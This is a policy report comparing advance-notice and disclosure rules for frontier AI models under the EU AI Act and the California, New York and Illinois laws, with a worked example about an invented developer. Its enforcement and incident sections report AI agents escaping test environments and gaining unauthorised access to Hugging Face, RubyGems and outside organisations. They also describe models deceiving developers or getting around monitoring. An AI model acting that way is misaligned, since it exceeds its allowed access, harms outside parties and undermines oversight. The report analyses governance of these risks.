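# Which AI Model Releases Should Require Advance Notice to Boards or Regulators

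## What an advance-notice rule has to decide

An advance-notice rule requires an AI developer to tell a government agency or its own board of directors about a model before putting it into use. These rules concern large general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learned from enormous amounts of text and other data and can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Governments want early notice in large part because some of the models' abilities, such as finding security holes in other programs, help attackers as much as defenders.

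Advance-notice rules differ widely, though people often describe them in the same words. One may require a document on launch day, and another a month's warning.

### From the end of training to open weights

Training has two main phases. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the model learns general patterns from its data. In post-training, the developer adapts it for particular kinds of work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, describes developers alternating between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. So training rarely ends on a single clear date, and a company may have a usable early version while still working on the final one.

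A company's employees usually get a new model before the public does. Internal use means using a model inside the company that built it, before or without any release. Staff write code and run research with the model, and look for its faults. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before releasing it to the public. The paper also points out that an internal model may have access to the company's own code and training systems, and that outsiders know very little about what it does there.

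A company releases a model when it makes the model available to anyone outside the company, through an app, an interface for programmers or a download. Many companies now use a staged release, opening the model first to selected partners, then to wider groups, and finally to anyone who signs up, which is called general access. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) argues for staging because the developer can correct or withdraw the model with little disruption if a fault turns up while only a few customers have access.

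Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's tests and risks, gives dates for part of this path. Early signs in training worried Anthropic enough that it held a 24-hour internal review before giving staff wide access to an early version on 24 February 2026. Outside groups, including government organisations, tested the model for dangerous abilities. On 7 April, six weeks after staff received the early version, Anthropic announced that it would offer the model to a small number of partners for cybersecurity work, but not to the general public.

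The last step, which many developers never take, is to publish the weights, the numbers that training sets inside the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, so its developer cannot recall it, and users can strip out its safeguards more easily. Even a limited release of weights can become a general one. Meta let approved researchers download its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted the weights on several websites (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation*). *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) proposes treating release as a scale with six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Much of the difficulty in writing a notice rule is choosing which point on that scale counts as "release".

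### What notice is for, and what it costs

The simplest reason to require notice is to give people time to prepare. If a new model can find flaws in widely used software, its maintainers will want to fix them before millions of people get the same ability. Security researchers already keep a flaw secret until the company concerned has had a chance to fix it. Anderljung and colleagues use this practice as an analogy to argue that developers should hold back the weights of potentially dangerous models until they can show that deployment is safe.

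Notice can also act as a check on the developer's judgement. The company that decides whether a model is safe enough also earns money by releasing it, and other people would bear much of the harm from a mistake. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that developers' incentives do not match the public interest and that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. Notice improves regulators' access to information but not their expertise, so an agency that cannot interpret test results would still be a weak check on the company that ran the tests.

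An advance-notice rule also has to decide what records companies must keep. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose that companies write down each consequential decision before acting on it, including who supplied the evidence, who objected and who decided. After an accident, a reviewer could then judge the decision by what the company knew at the time, and a company that had ignored a warning could not claim it had never received one. They concede that the record serves no purpose if no consequence can follow from it.

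The obvious drawback is delay, both for customers and for defenders who could have used the model to find and repair flaws. Unclear standards make the delay worse. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that under US government reviews in 2026, outsiders didn't know what made a model too dangerous to release or what would make it safe enough.

Leaks are a more awkward problem, because the filings most useful to agencies are also the most useful to steal. A detailed account of how a model helps with making a biological weapon is valuable to both a health agency and a terrorist. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that agencies collect only the information they clearly need and show it to few people. This is sensible, but it requires agencies to decide in advance what they will need.

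A filing may also go unread. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that a flood of reports could hide the important ones. The warning is about reports of harm after release, but it also applies to notices before release, because an agency that hears about every minor update will start to skim. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) adds that a developer who must hand over the results of its safety tests has a reason to run fewer demanding tests.

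### Four duties that sound alike

Take an invented company, Tarn, with a model called Tarn 3 and the following calendar for 2027:

- 1 March: training ends
- 15 March: staff begin internal use
- 3 May: a dozen partner companies get a preview
- 1 June: general access
- 1 September: Tarn publishes the weights

Suppose the rule covers only general access. Suppose also that Tarn 3 can break into a common type of hospital software, that Tarn has not noticed, and that a government agency needs 13 days with Tarn's file to discover this capability.

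| Duty | What Tarn does | Earliest general access | When the agency finds the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication at release | Posts a report on 1 June | 1 June | 14 June, 13 days after access opens |
| Advance notice | Sends the file on 28 May | 1 June | 10 June, nine days after access opens |
| Notice with a 30-day waiting period | Sends the file on 28 May, then waits | 27 June | 10 June, 17 days before access opens |
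| Approval | Sends the file on 28 May, then waits for consent | Whenever the agency consents | 10 June, with access still closed |

Publication informs the public and may keep the company honest about its next model, but it gives nobody time to prepare for the current one. A confidential report due on release day has the same weakness. For example, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has signatories send their model report, which covers a model's risks, tests and safeguards, by the time they place the model on the market.

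An advance-notice rule requires the developer to give information before an event but does not by itself require the recipient's consent. If the rule says only "before release", Tarn could comply by sending its file on the evening of 31 May. A waiting period prevents this by forbidding the developer to go ahead for a fixed time after notice. A rule that calls for notice "at least 30 days before release" has much the same effect, since a company that files late must either delay the release or break the rule. In both cases, if the agency says nothing, Tarn may go ahead once the 30 days are up.

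Under an approval rule, silence blocks the release. In *Modes of Regulatory Enforcement and the Problem of Administrative Discretion*, Bhagwat (1999) argues that the company bears the burden of delay and inaction when it needs permission first, whereas the agency bears it when it can only pursue violations afterwards. He grants that requiring permission can prevent irreparable harm, but thinks legislatures should be very cautious about it because it gives officials a great deal of power that courts and even their own superiors rarely review.

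*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation, the system drug regulators use, as one in which the regulator requires tests and then uses the data to decide whether a product may go forward. Carpenter and Ezell argue that most of the expense lies in the tests and comparatively little in the decision. The veto gives companies a reason to run the tests well. A rule that requires tests and reports but gives the government no veto is a disclosure rule, however much paperwork it involves.

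A duty to give notice can grow into a stricter one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends phasing in such duties, with developers first notifying the government of large training runs, later submitting a risk assessment, and eventually perhaps needing permission. Duties can also grow without a new law. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the Trump administration's framework for advanced models as a de facto licensing system. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) says developers have mostly not objected to government testing, and that what the government does after it gains access matters more. Many of these companies hold government contracts, which may make it hard for them to tell a request from an order.

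### The five choices

An advance-notice rule has to specify what triggers notice, who receives it, how early, what information it must include, and what the recipient may then do.

The trigger is the fact that makes notice due. A common trigger is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A 2023 US executive order included a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which would take a machine doing a billion billion operations a second about three years to reach. Another possible trigger is a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which further duties or safeguards apply, such as the ability to guide a non-expert through making a biological weapon. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up research enough to compress two years of progress into one. Companies set many of these thresholds themselves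 in a company safety policy, which states publicly what risks the developer tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold.

Models also change after release, so a rule needs to define substantial modification, meaning a change to an existing model large enough to count as a new release. Further training on specialised data can qualify, as can connecting the model to new tools. If Tarn trains Tarn 3 on chemistry in October and links it to laboratory equipment, the model's risks may change even though its name does not. A rule can also require notice each time a new group of users gets access. Tarn would then give separate notices for the preview in May, general access in June and the release of the weights in September.

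The recipient may be a regulator, a board, or both. The most relevant government bodies are the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models. Kolt and colleagues want any government recipient to be able to keep secrets, understand what it receives, act on it and stay independent. They doubt that one agency should receive everything, since cybersecurity and biosecurity specialists often work elsewhere.

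A board and a regulator need different information because they make different decisions. Tarn's directors must decide whether the company should go ahead on 1 June. They need management's reasons, the objections of Tarn's own safety staff, any departure from the company's safety policy and an estimate of what a month's delay would cost. An honest account of a few pages may be enough, but it normally comes from the executives whose plan the directors are supposed to question. The regulator has to judge the danger to people outside the company and compare Tarn 3 with rival models, so it has little use for Tarn's business case. It needs the test results themselves, the safeguards, and a list of who will get access and when, preferably in a form that other developers also use.

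Lead time is the interval between notice and a specified event, and the choice of event greatly affects when notice is due. If Tarn must give thirty days' notice before general access, notice is due on 2 May, one day before the partners get access. If the event is the preview, notice is due on 3 April, when staff have been using the model for nearly three weeks. If it is internal use, notice is due on 13 February, when training has not finished and Tarn has no final test results to send. Earlier notice gives recipients more time to act but less information. Kolt and colleagues leave open whether to count days from deployment or to require notice when a model reaches some level of capability or risk, which they note is harder to define.

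Kolt and colleagues divide the contents of a notice into how the developer built the model and plans to deploy it, the model's risks and harms, and the measures against them. They would give details of development only to governments and share the rest with outside experts and with other developers who report in return. For models in internal use, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) adds governance to the list, alongside capabilities, usage and safeguards. Some of this should never be public, such as a company's defences against its own employees, which Delaney and colleagues would put in a confidential annex because publishing them would show a disloyal employee what to avoid.

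A rule may let the board or regulator only read the file. It may also give them an information right, which entitles them to be told something or to demand it, so they can seek what an incomplete file leaves out. Beyond that, it may let them test the model, publish an objection, impose conditions, extend the wait or forbid the release. If the agency in Tarn's case can only read the file, then on 10 June it may know about the hospital software but have no legal means of warning the hospitals, because it received the file in confidence.

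## The European Union: notice at a training-compute threshold and a report before sale

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, when a model reaches a set amount of training compute. This can happen months before anyone outside the company uses the model. The notice contains little beyond the compute figure. Most of the leading developers have agreed to send a fuller model report to the Commission's AI Office, but it is due only by the day the model goes on sale.

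### From threshold to fine

The Act places some duties on the providers of every general-purpose model sold in the EU, such as publishing a summary of the training data. The Commission's guidelines count a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

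Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger that the most capable models could do large-scale harm across the EU. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong in this group once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the figure in the 2023 US order. A developer can calculate training compute before there is a model to test, though compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

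Under Article 52, the developer, which the Act calls the provider, must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". The text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page requires only the information needed to show that the model qualifies. An estimate of training compute would probably be enough, without any test results.

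In the same notice, a provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. It might show, for example, that the model learned so inefficiently that much smaller ones outperform it. The provider has to prove its case, and the Commission must reject arguments that lack enough evidence. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria, listed in an annex to the Act, include the model's size, benchmark results and number of users. Designation can catch a small but capable model, though often only after people have started using it and noticed how capable it is. The provider can request a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission may also designate a model if its provider failed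 to give the required notice.

Article 55 requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce the risks. The provider must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model from theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents among the risks these providers must address.

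Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a provider for answering a formal request with false or incomplete information, or for refusing access to a model (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

### When the two weeks begin

A developer normally knows how much compute a model will take long before training ends, because training takes a lot of planning and companies allocate the chips in advance. Recital 112 in the Act's preamble gives this as the reason for starting the notice period early (*Recital 112*, on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

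Tarn 3 has 200 billion active parameters, the ones it uses to process any given piece of text, and Tarn plans to train it on 30 trillion tokens, or word fragments. A standard estimate of training compute multiplies the product of these two figures by six, because each active parameter takes part in about six operations per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve it.

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

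That is 3.6 times the threshold. If Tarn's chips together perform 2 × 10^19 operations a second, the run takes 1.8 million seconds, or just under 21 days. It passes 10^25 FLOP after 500,000 seconds, on day six.

Suppose Tarn reserves the chips and settles on Tarn 3's size on 7 December 2026, and training starts on 1 February 2027. Tarn knows on 7 December that the model will cross the threshold, so notice is due two weeks later, on 21 December. That is six weeks before training starts and more than five months before general access on 1 June. If the two weeks ran from the day the model actually crosses the threshold, 6 February, notice would be due on 20 February, the day before the run ends.

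Tarn could reply that plans change and that it didn't know until the run was under way. The Commission would need Tarn's internal documents to prove otherwise. The first draft of the EU's Code of Practice, in November 2024, asked for notice two weeks before training. Tarn's deadline would then have been 18 January, which would have given the Commission less time, but the start of a training run is much easier to verify than the moment a company knew something.

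Some models cross the threshold later than their developers expect. The Act counts cumulative compute, so a model that finishes pre-training at 9 × 10^24 FLOP will pass 10^25 if the developer uses another 2 × 10^24 on post-training. A company that decides late to do this extra training may learn that its model will cross the threshold only two weeks before the Commission does.

Recital 112 also describes early notice as especially important for open-weight models, because the Act's requirements are harder to apply after release.

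### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act leaves most of the detail on testing and reporting to the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted. Providers can sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't sign must show it another way. The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets the deadlines.

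Signatories first need a framework, the Code's name for a company safety policy. It must set out which levels of risk the company accepts and who is responsible for managing them. The company must approve the framework no later than four weeks after its Article 52 notice and at least two weeks before the model goes on the EU market. It must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. Since a framework covers all of a company's models, a developer that already has one may have nothing new to send when it trains its next model.

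In the model report, the company explains why it considers the particular model's risks acceptable and how it decided to go ahead. The report gives all the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation so that the AI Office can judge what the scores mean. It also describes the safeguards and their limitations, and includes any available reports from outside testers.

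Signatories must give the AI Office this report "by the time they place a model on the market". They can send it up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers them to be acting in good faith and they supply an interim report. The interim report must give the company's reasons for going ahead and any developments that change the wider risks, such as a much more efficient training method, but it need not include the full test results.

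If Tarn signs the Code, has no earlier framework and offers its preview only outside the EU, its calendar looks like this:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7 December 2026 | Tarn settles on the size of Tarn 3 |
| 21 December | Article 52 notice is due |
| 18 January 2027 | Tarn must have approved its framework |
| 25 January | The AI Office must have the framework |
| 1 February | Pre-training starts |
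| 6 February | Training compute passes 10^25 FLOP |
| 1 June | General access opens, and the model report or an interim report is due |
| 22 June | The full report is due, if Tarn sent an interim one |

If the AI Office again needs 13 days to discover the danger to hospitals, Tarn's use of the whole extension delays the discovery from 14 June to 5 July, nearly five weeks after access opened. The December notice gives the Office a chance to discover the danger sooner, but only if it asks follow-up questions or asks to test the model.

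Tarn's report would probably be due earlier, on 3 May, if one of the preview partners were in the EU. The Act treats supplying a model for use in the course of business as making it available on the market, even when the model is free.

Some of the most useful advance notice of a new model is in documents about other models. In each model report, the company must outline how it intends to develop the model over the next six months and how its future models may differ. In its framework, the company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far. Under the Code, these forecasts may change, but an official who reads them carefully should have some idea of what is coming.

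Signatories to the Code promise to release a model only if they find the risks acceptable by their own published criteria, and they don't need the AI Office to agree. The Code recommends that a committee of directors, or another independent body, oversee how the company manages these risks. It also expects someone in the company to assure that body that the process works. The Code sets no deadline for telling directors about a particular model.

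### Updates, similar models and secrecy

A signatory must update its model report when it has reason to believe that its original case for the model's safety no longer holds. The Code gives further post-training, access to new tools and more computing power per answer as examples of possible causes. If the signatory makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment and updated report before customers get the changed model.

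The AI Office may still receive the update after launch, because the company has five business days to send it. Suppose Tarn connects Tarn 3 to laboratory equipment in October. It would have to reassess the risk of biological weapons before launching the new feature, but the Office might not read the assessment until a week after launch. The rule is a reasonable way to make companies reassess risks, but it does little to give anyone else time to react.

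Signatories must also send an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip it if the model hasn't changed or if they are less than a month from launching a better one.

Changes by other companies rarely lead to a new notice. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, which for Tarn 3 would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. After Tarn publishes the weights in September, a small company could remove the safeguards with a tiny fraction of that compute.

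The Code sets lighter requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that already meets its criteria for a safe reference model. If the company justifies the comparison in the model report, it doesn't have to publish a summary of that report. If the comparison holds for every risk the company has identified, it can also skip the six-monthly updates. This should leave the AI Office with much less to read about minor versions, but it depends on the company choosing a fair comparison.

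The AI Office gets the model report without redactions, unless a national security law that applies to the company requires them. That exception could matter for American developers if the US government classified some test results. The Act's confidentiality rules protect what the Office receives. The public gets a summary only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the company may remove from it commercial secrets and anything that would weaken its safeguards.

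### Enforcement since August 2026

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, as Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta hasn't signed any of it. Meta has the same duties under Articles 52 and 55 as the others but hasn't accepted the Code's deadlines.

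Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets. Companies do not have to publish their notices, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether they file them before training, during it or late. The threshold is still 10^25 FLOP, though the Commission can change it without a new law. The 2026 amendments to the Act postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI but did not change the notice procedure.

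The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, order a provider to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. Before ordering such measures, it normally holds talks with the provider, which can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. Detailed rules on testing and fines took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

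The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests (Borak 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). According to Cornelißen, the requests went mainly to companies that weren't already in informal contact with the AI Office. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency was also testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

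Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirms the requests. The AI Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since.

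In another case, OpenAI's models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file the incident report that the Act required, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). The Code requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. If companies can miss a deadline for reporting something that has already happened, the Commission has some reason to worry about notices that depend on what a company expects to happen.

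Critics mostly want the Commission to do more with the powers it has. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, argues that requests for information are a necessary first step but won't enforce the Act by themselves. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, sees a weakness in recalls because a provider can say it has shut down the offending model and now uses a different one. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier has replied that the Act is "not just a set of rules on paper anymore", and that in extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

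Staffing may limit this more than the law does. A Commission official told Soares in July that the AI Office had 145 staff, with 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an AI risk management group, wants those people to focus on the few companies with the most capable models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. A small team can check that a compute estimate exceeds a threshold more easily than it can work through hundreds of pages of test results.

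### Models that are not on the EU market

The summer's incidents happened during testing, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model at that stage. Its definition of a general-purpose model, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 52* page reproduces, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Constantin reports that some lawyers think this puts testing outside the Act. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, describes the Act as product legislation and told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models.

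The Commission takes a broader view, and told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks runs "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Article 52 gives this reading some support because it can require notice before training ends, which would make little sense if the Act ignored every model still in development. The argument is much weaker for a model that the developer intends to keep in the laboratory than for one it plans to sell in the EU.

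A provider probably has no obligations to the Commission for a model that never reaches the EU market. The Act applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the market in the Union, wherever they are based. Its preamble excludes models used purely for internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. If a model goes only to selected partners, as Claude Mythos Preview did, the provider's obligations depend largely on whether any partner received it in the EU.

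Tarn could therefore train Tarn 3 at 3.6 times the threshold, use it internally and launch it only in the United States without notifying EU regulators. If it decided a year later to sell the model in Europe, it would have to give notice then. In the meantime, someone in another country could use Tarn 3 to break into a European hospital's computers.

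## California, New York and Illinois: disclosure at release and summaries of internal use

California, New York and Illinois each require developers to publish a report on a new model by the time they release it. Unlike the EU, these states don't require notice when training passes a compute threshold, and none sets a number of days between the report and the release. State officials therefore learn about most new models when the public does. The main exception is the confidential summary of risks from internal use that California and Illinois require from large developers every few months, which can arrive before the model's release.

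### Which developers SB 53 covers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. A year earlier, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, and asked a group of experts to suggest a different approach.

SB 53 applies to "frontier models", general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The total includes any compute the developer later uses for fine-tuning or other material modifications, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws.

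Tarn 3, at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, falls well short of the threshold, so Tarn could release it in California without publishing anything. To see how the state laws work, suppose that Tarn trains the model on 90 trillion tokens instead of 30 trillion and rents enough extra chips to stay on schedule. Training then takes 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP, just over the threshold.

A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model on which it intends to use that much compute, but it doesn't have to tell the state that it has started.

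Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. A smaller frontier developer must still publish a report when it releases a model, but the report doesn't have to discuss risk. It only has to give the company's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. SB 53's fines also apply only to large developers, so a start-up with $400 million in revenue would face no fine under SB 53 for failing to publish the report, even if its model were very dangerous.

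### Nothing before release day

Under SB 53, the report is due "before, or concurrently with" the deployment of a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to follow its framework, the law's term for a company safety policy. The company doesn't need to write a separate report if a system card already contains this information.

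The company publishes the report on its website and doesn't have to send it to any official first. The company may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

Under SB 53, deploying a model means making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Access that is mainly for developing or evaluating the model doesn't count. Whether Tarn's preview in May triggers the report therefore depends on what the dozen partners do with the model:

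| What the partners do | Report due | Lead time before partner access | Lead time before general access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly evaluate the model | 1 June | None | None |
| Use it in their own business | 3 May | None | 29 days |

If an agency again needs 13 days to find the danger to hospitals, it finds it on 14 June in the first case. In the second, it finds it on 16 May, while only the partners have access. The state gets this extra time only if Tarn chooses to release a preview first. Even then, 13 days is optimistic, because the agency in the example had Tarn's full file, whereas SB 53 gives the public a summary.

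Tarn might also have no duty to assess this danger. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading its developer's or user's control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight". If Tarn 3 can break into hospital software only while a criminal directs it, the risk probably falls outside the definition. Few developers would omit this ability from a system card, but the law largely leaves that decision to them.

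SB 53 doesn't define substantial modification either. A large developer must explain in its framework how it decides when a change is big enough to need a new report. When Tarn links Tarn 3 to laboratory equipment in October, Tarn's own policy will largely determine whether it discloses the change. The policy is public and Tarn can be fined for breaking it, so Tarn can't easily depart from it in October, but it could write a lenient policy in the first place.

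### Summaries of internal use

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer gives the Office in writing.

Suppose Tarn sends its summaries on the last day of each quarter, and its staff begin using Tarn 3 on 15 March. If Tarn finishes assessing the risks of internal use on 25 March, the Office receives the summary on 31 March, two months before general access. If Tarn finishes eleven days later, on 5 April, the Office may not receive the summary until 30 June, 29 days after general access.

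The timing matters less if the summary contains little. SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment" but sets no deadline for making an assessment after internal use begins. A large developer must describe in its framework how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, and how it reviews its risk assessments before deciding to use a model extensively internally. An internal-use assessment may cover in detail whether Tarn 3 could disable Tarn's monitoring but include very little about what Tarn's customers could do with the model.

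Earlier versions of the bill would have made these assessments public. The final changes dropped public disclosure and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. The Office must limit access to staff who need the information, and the public can't obtain the summaries through a records request. This confidentiality probably makes the summaries more candid, but it also prevents outside experts from checking them, so the Office has to understand them without that help.

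Directors get some information under SB 53 too. Large developers must let employees who work on safety incidents report serious dangers anonymously inside the company, and must share those reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. The company doesn't have to share a report with a director whom the employee has accused. The quarterly schedule isn't tied to release dates, so a Tarn engineer's objection to the release on 10 May might not reach the board through this channel until July.

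### Incident reports and fines

A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, whether the incident occurs after a release or during internal use. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

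- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that leads to injury or death
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a model that causes injury or death
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

These definitions turned out to be narrow. OpenAI had clearly lost control of its agents when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Yet Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, thinks it is far from clear whether the attack triggered a report under California's law or the similar laws in New York and Illinois. The answer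 probably depends largely on the deception category, since the other three require injury, death or harm from a catastrophic risk.

OpenAI itself had disclosed the attack. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially false statement about its risks or breaks its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for these fines. The law doesn't let the Office of Emergency Services fine a developer, order a delay or forbid a release.

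### How New York and Illinois differ

New York and Illinois copied much of California's law. All three states use the 10^26 threshold and put heavier duties on developers with large revenues. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative-leaning think tank the American Enterprise Institute, groups the three laws as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

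| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | SB 315 |
| Signed | September 2025 | Final version, 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Model report due | By deployment | By deployment | By deployment |
| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
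| Usual incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Highest fine per violation | $1 million | $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Company disclosure in January 2027, frameworks and audits in January 2028 |

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, moved closer to California's law when Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the frameworks and model reports in the two laws as identical. Wiley, another law firm, describes some of the remaining provisions as a marked departure from California's in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The most important difference may be New York's new office, which can make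 rules. The office could perhaps require more detailed reports, but it would have a weaker legal basis for requiring them a month before deployment instead of at deployment.

Illinois went further in checking what companies say. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers. From 2028, each must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied and how well its internal controls work.

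The developer has 30 days after receiving the audit report to publish a redacted copy and send one to the state. An audit could reveal that Tarn skipped a test it had promised to run on Tarn 3, but perhaps not until many months after the release. The prospect of an audit may still make Tarn more careful beforehand. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of California's SB 53 would also have required annual audits, but only from 2030 so that the auditing industry had time to grow.

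From 2027, Illinois will also require a large developer to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state. The statement lists the company's names, offices, major owners and contact people, but nothing about its models. The developer must renew it every year and whenever the information changes materially or the model changes hands. A new release doesn't by itself require a new statement. The fine is $1,000 for each day the statement is missing. Officials should at least be able to find in it whom to call when something goes wrong, which is useful if an incident report is due within 72 hours. New York has a similar requirement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

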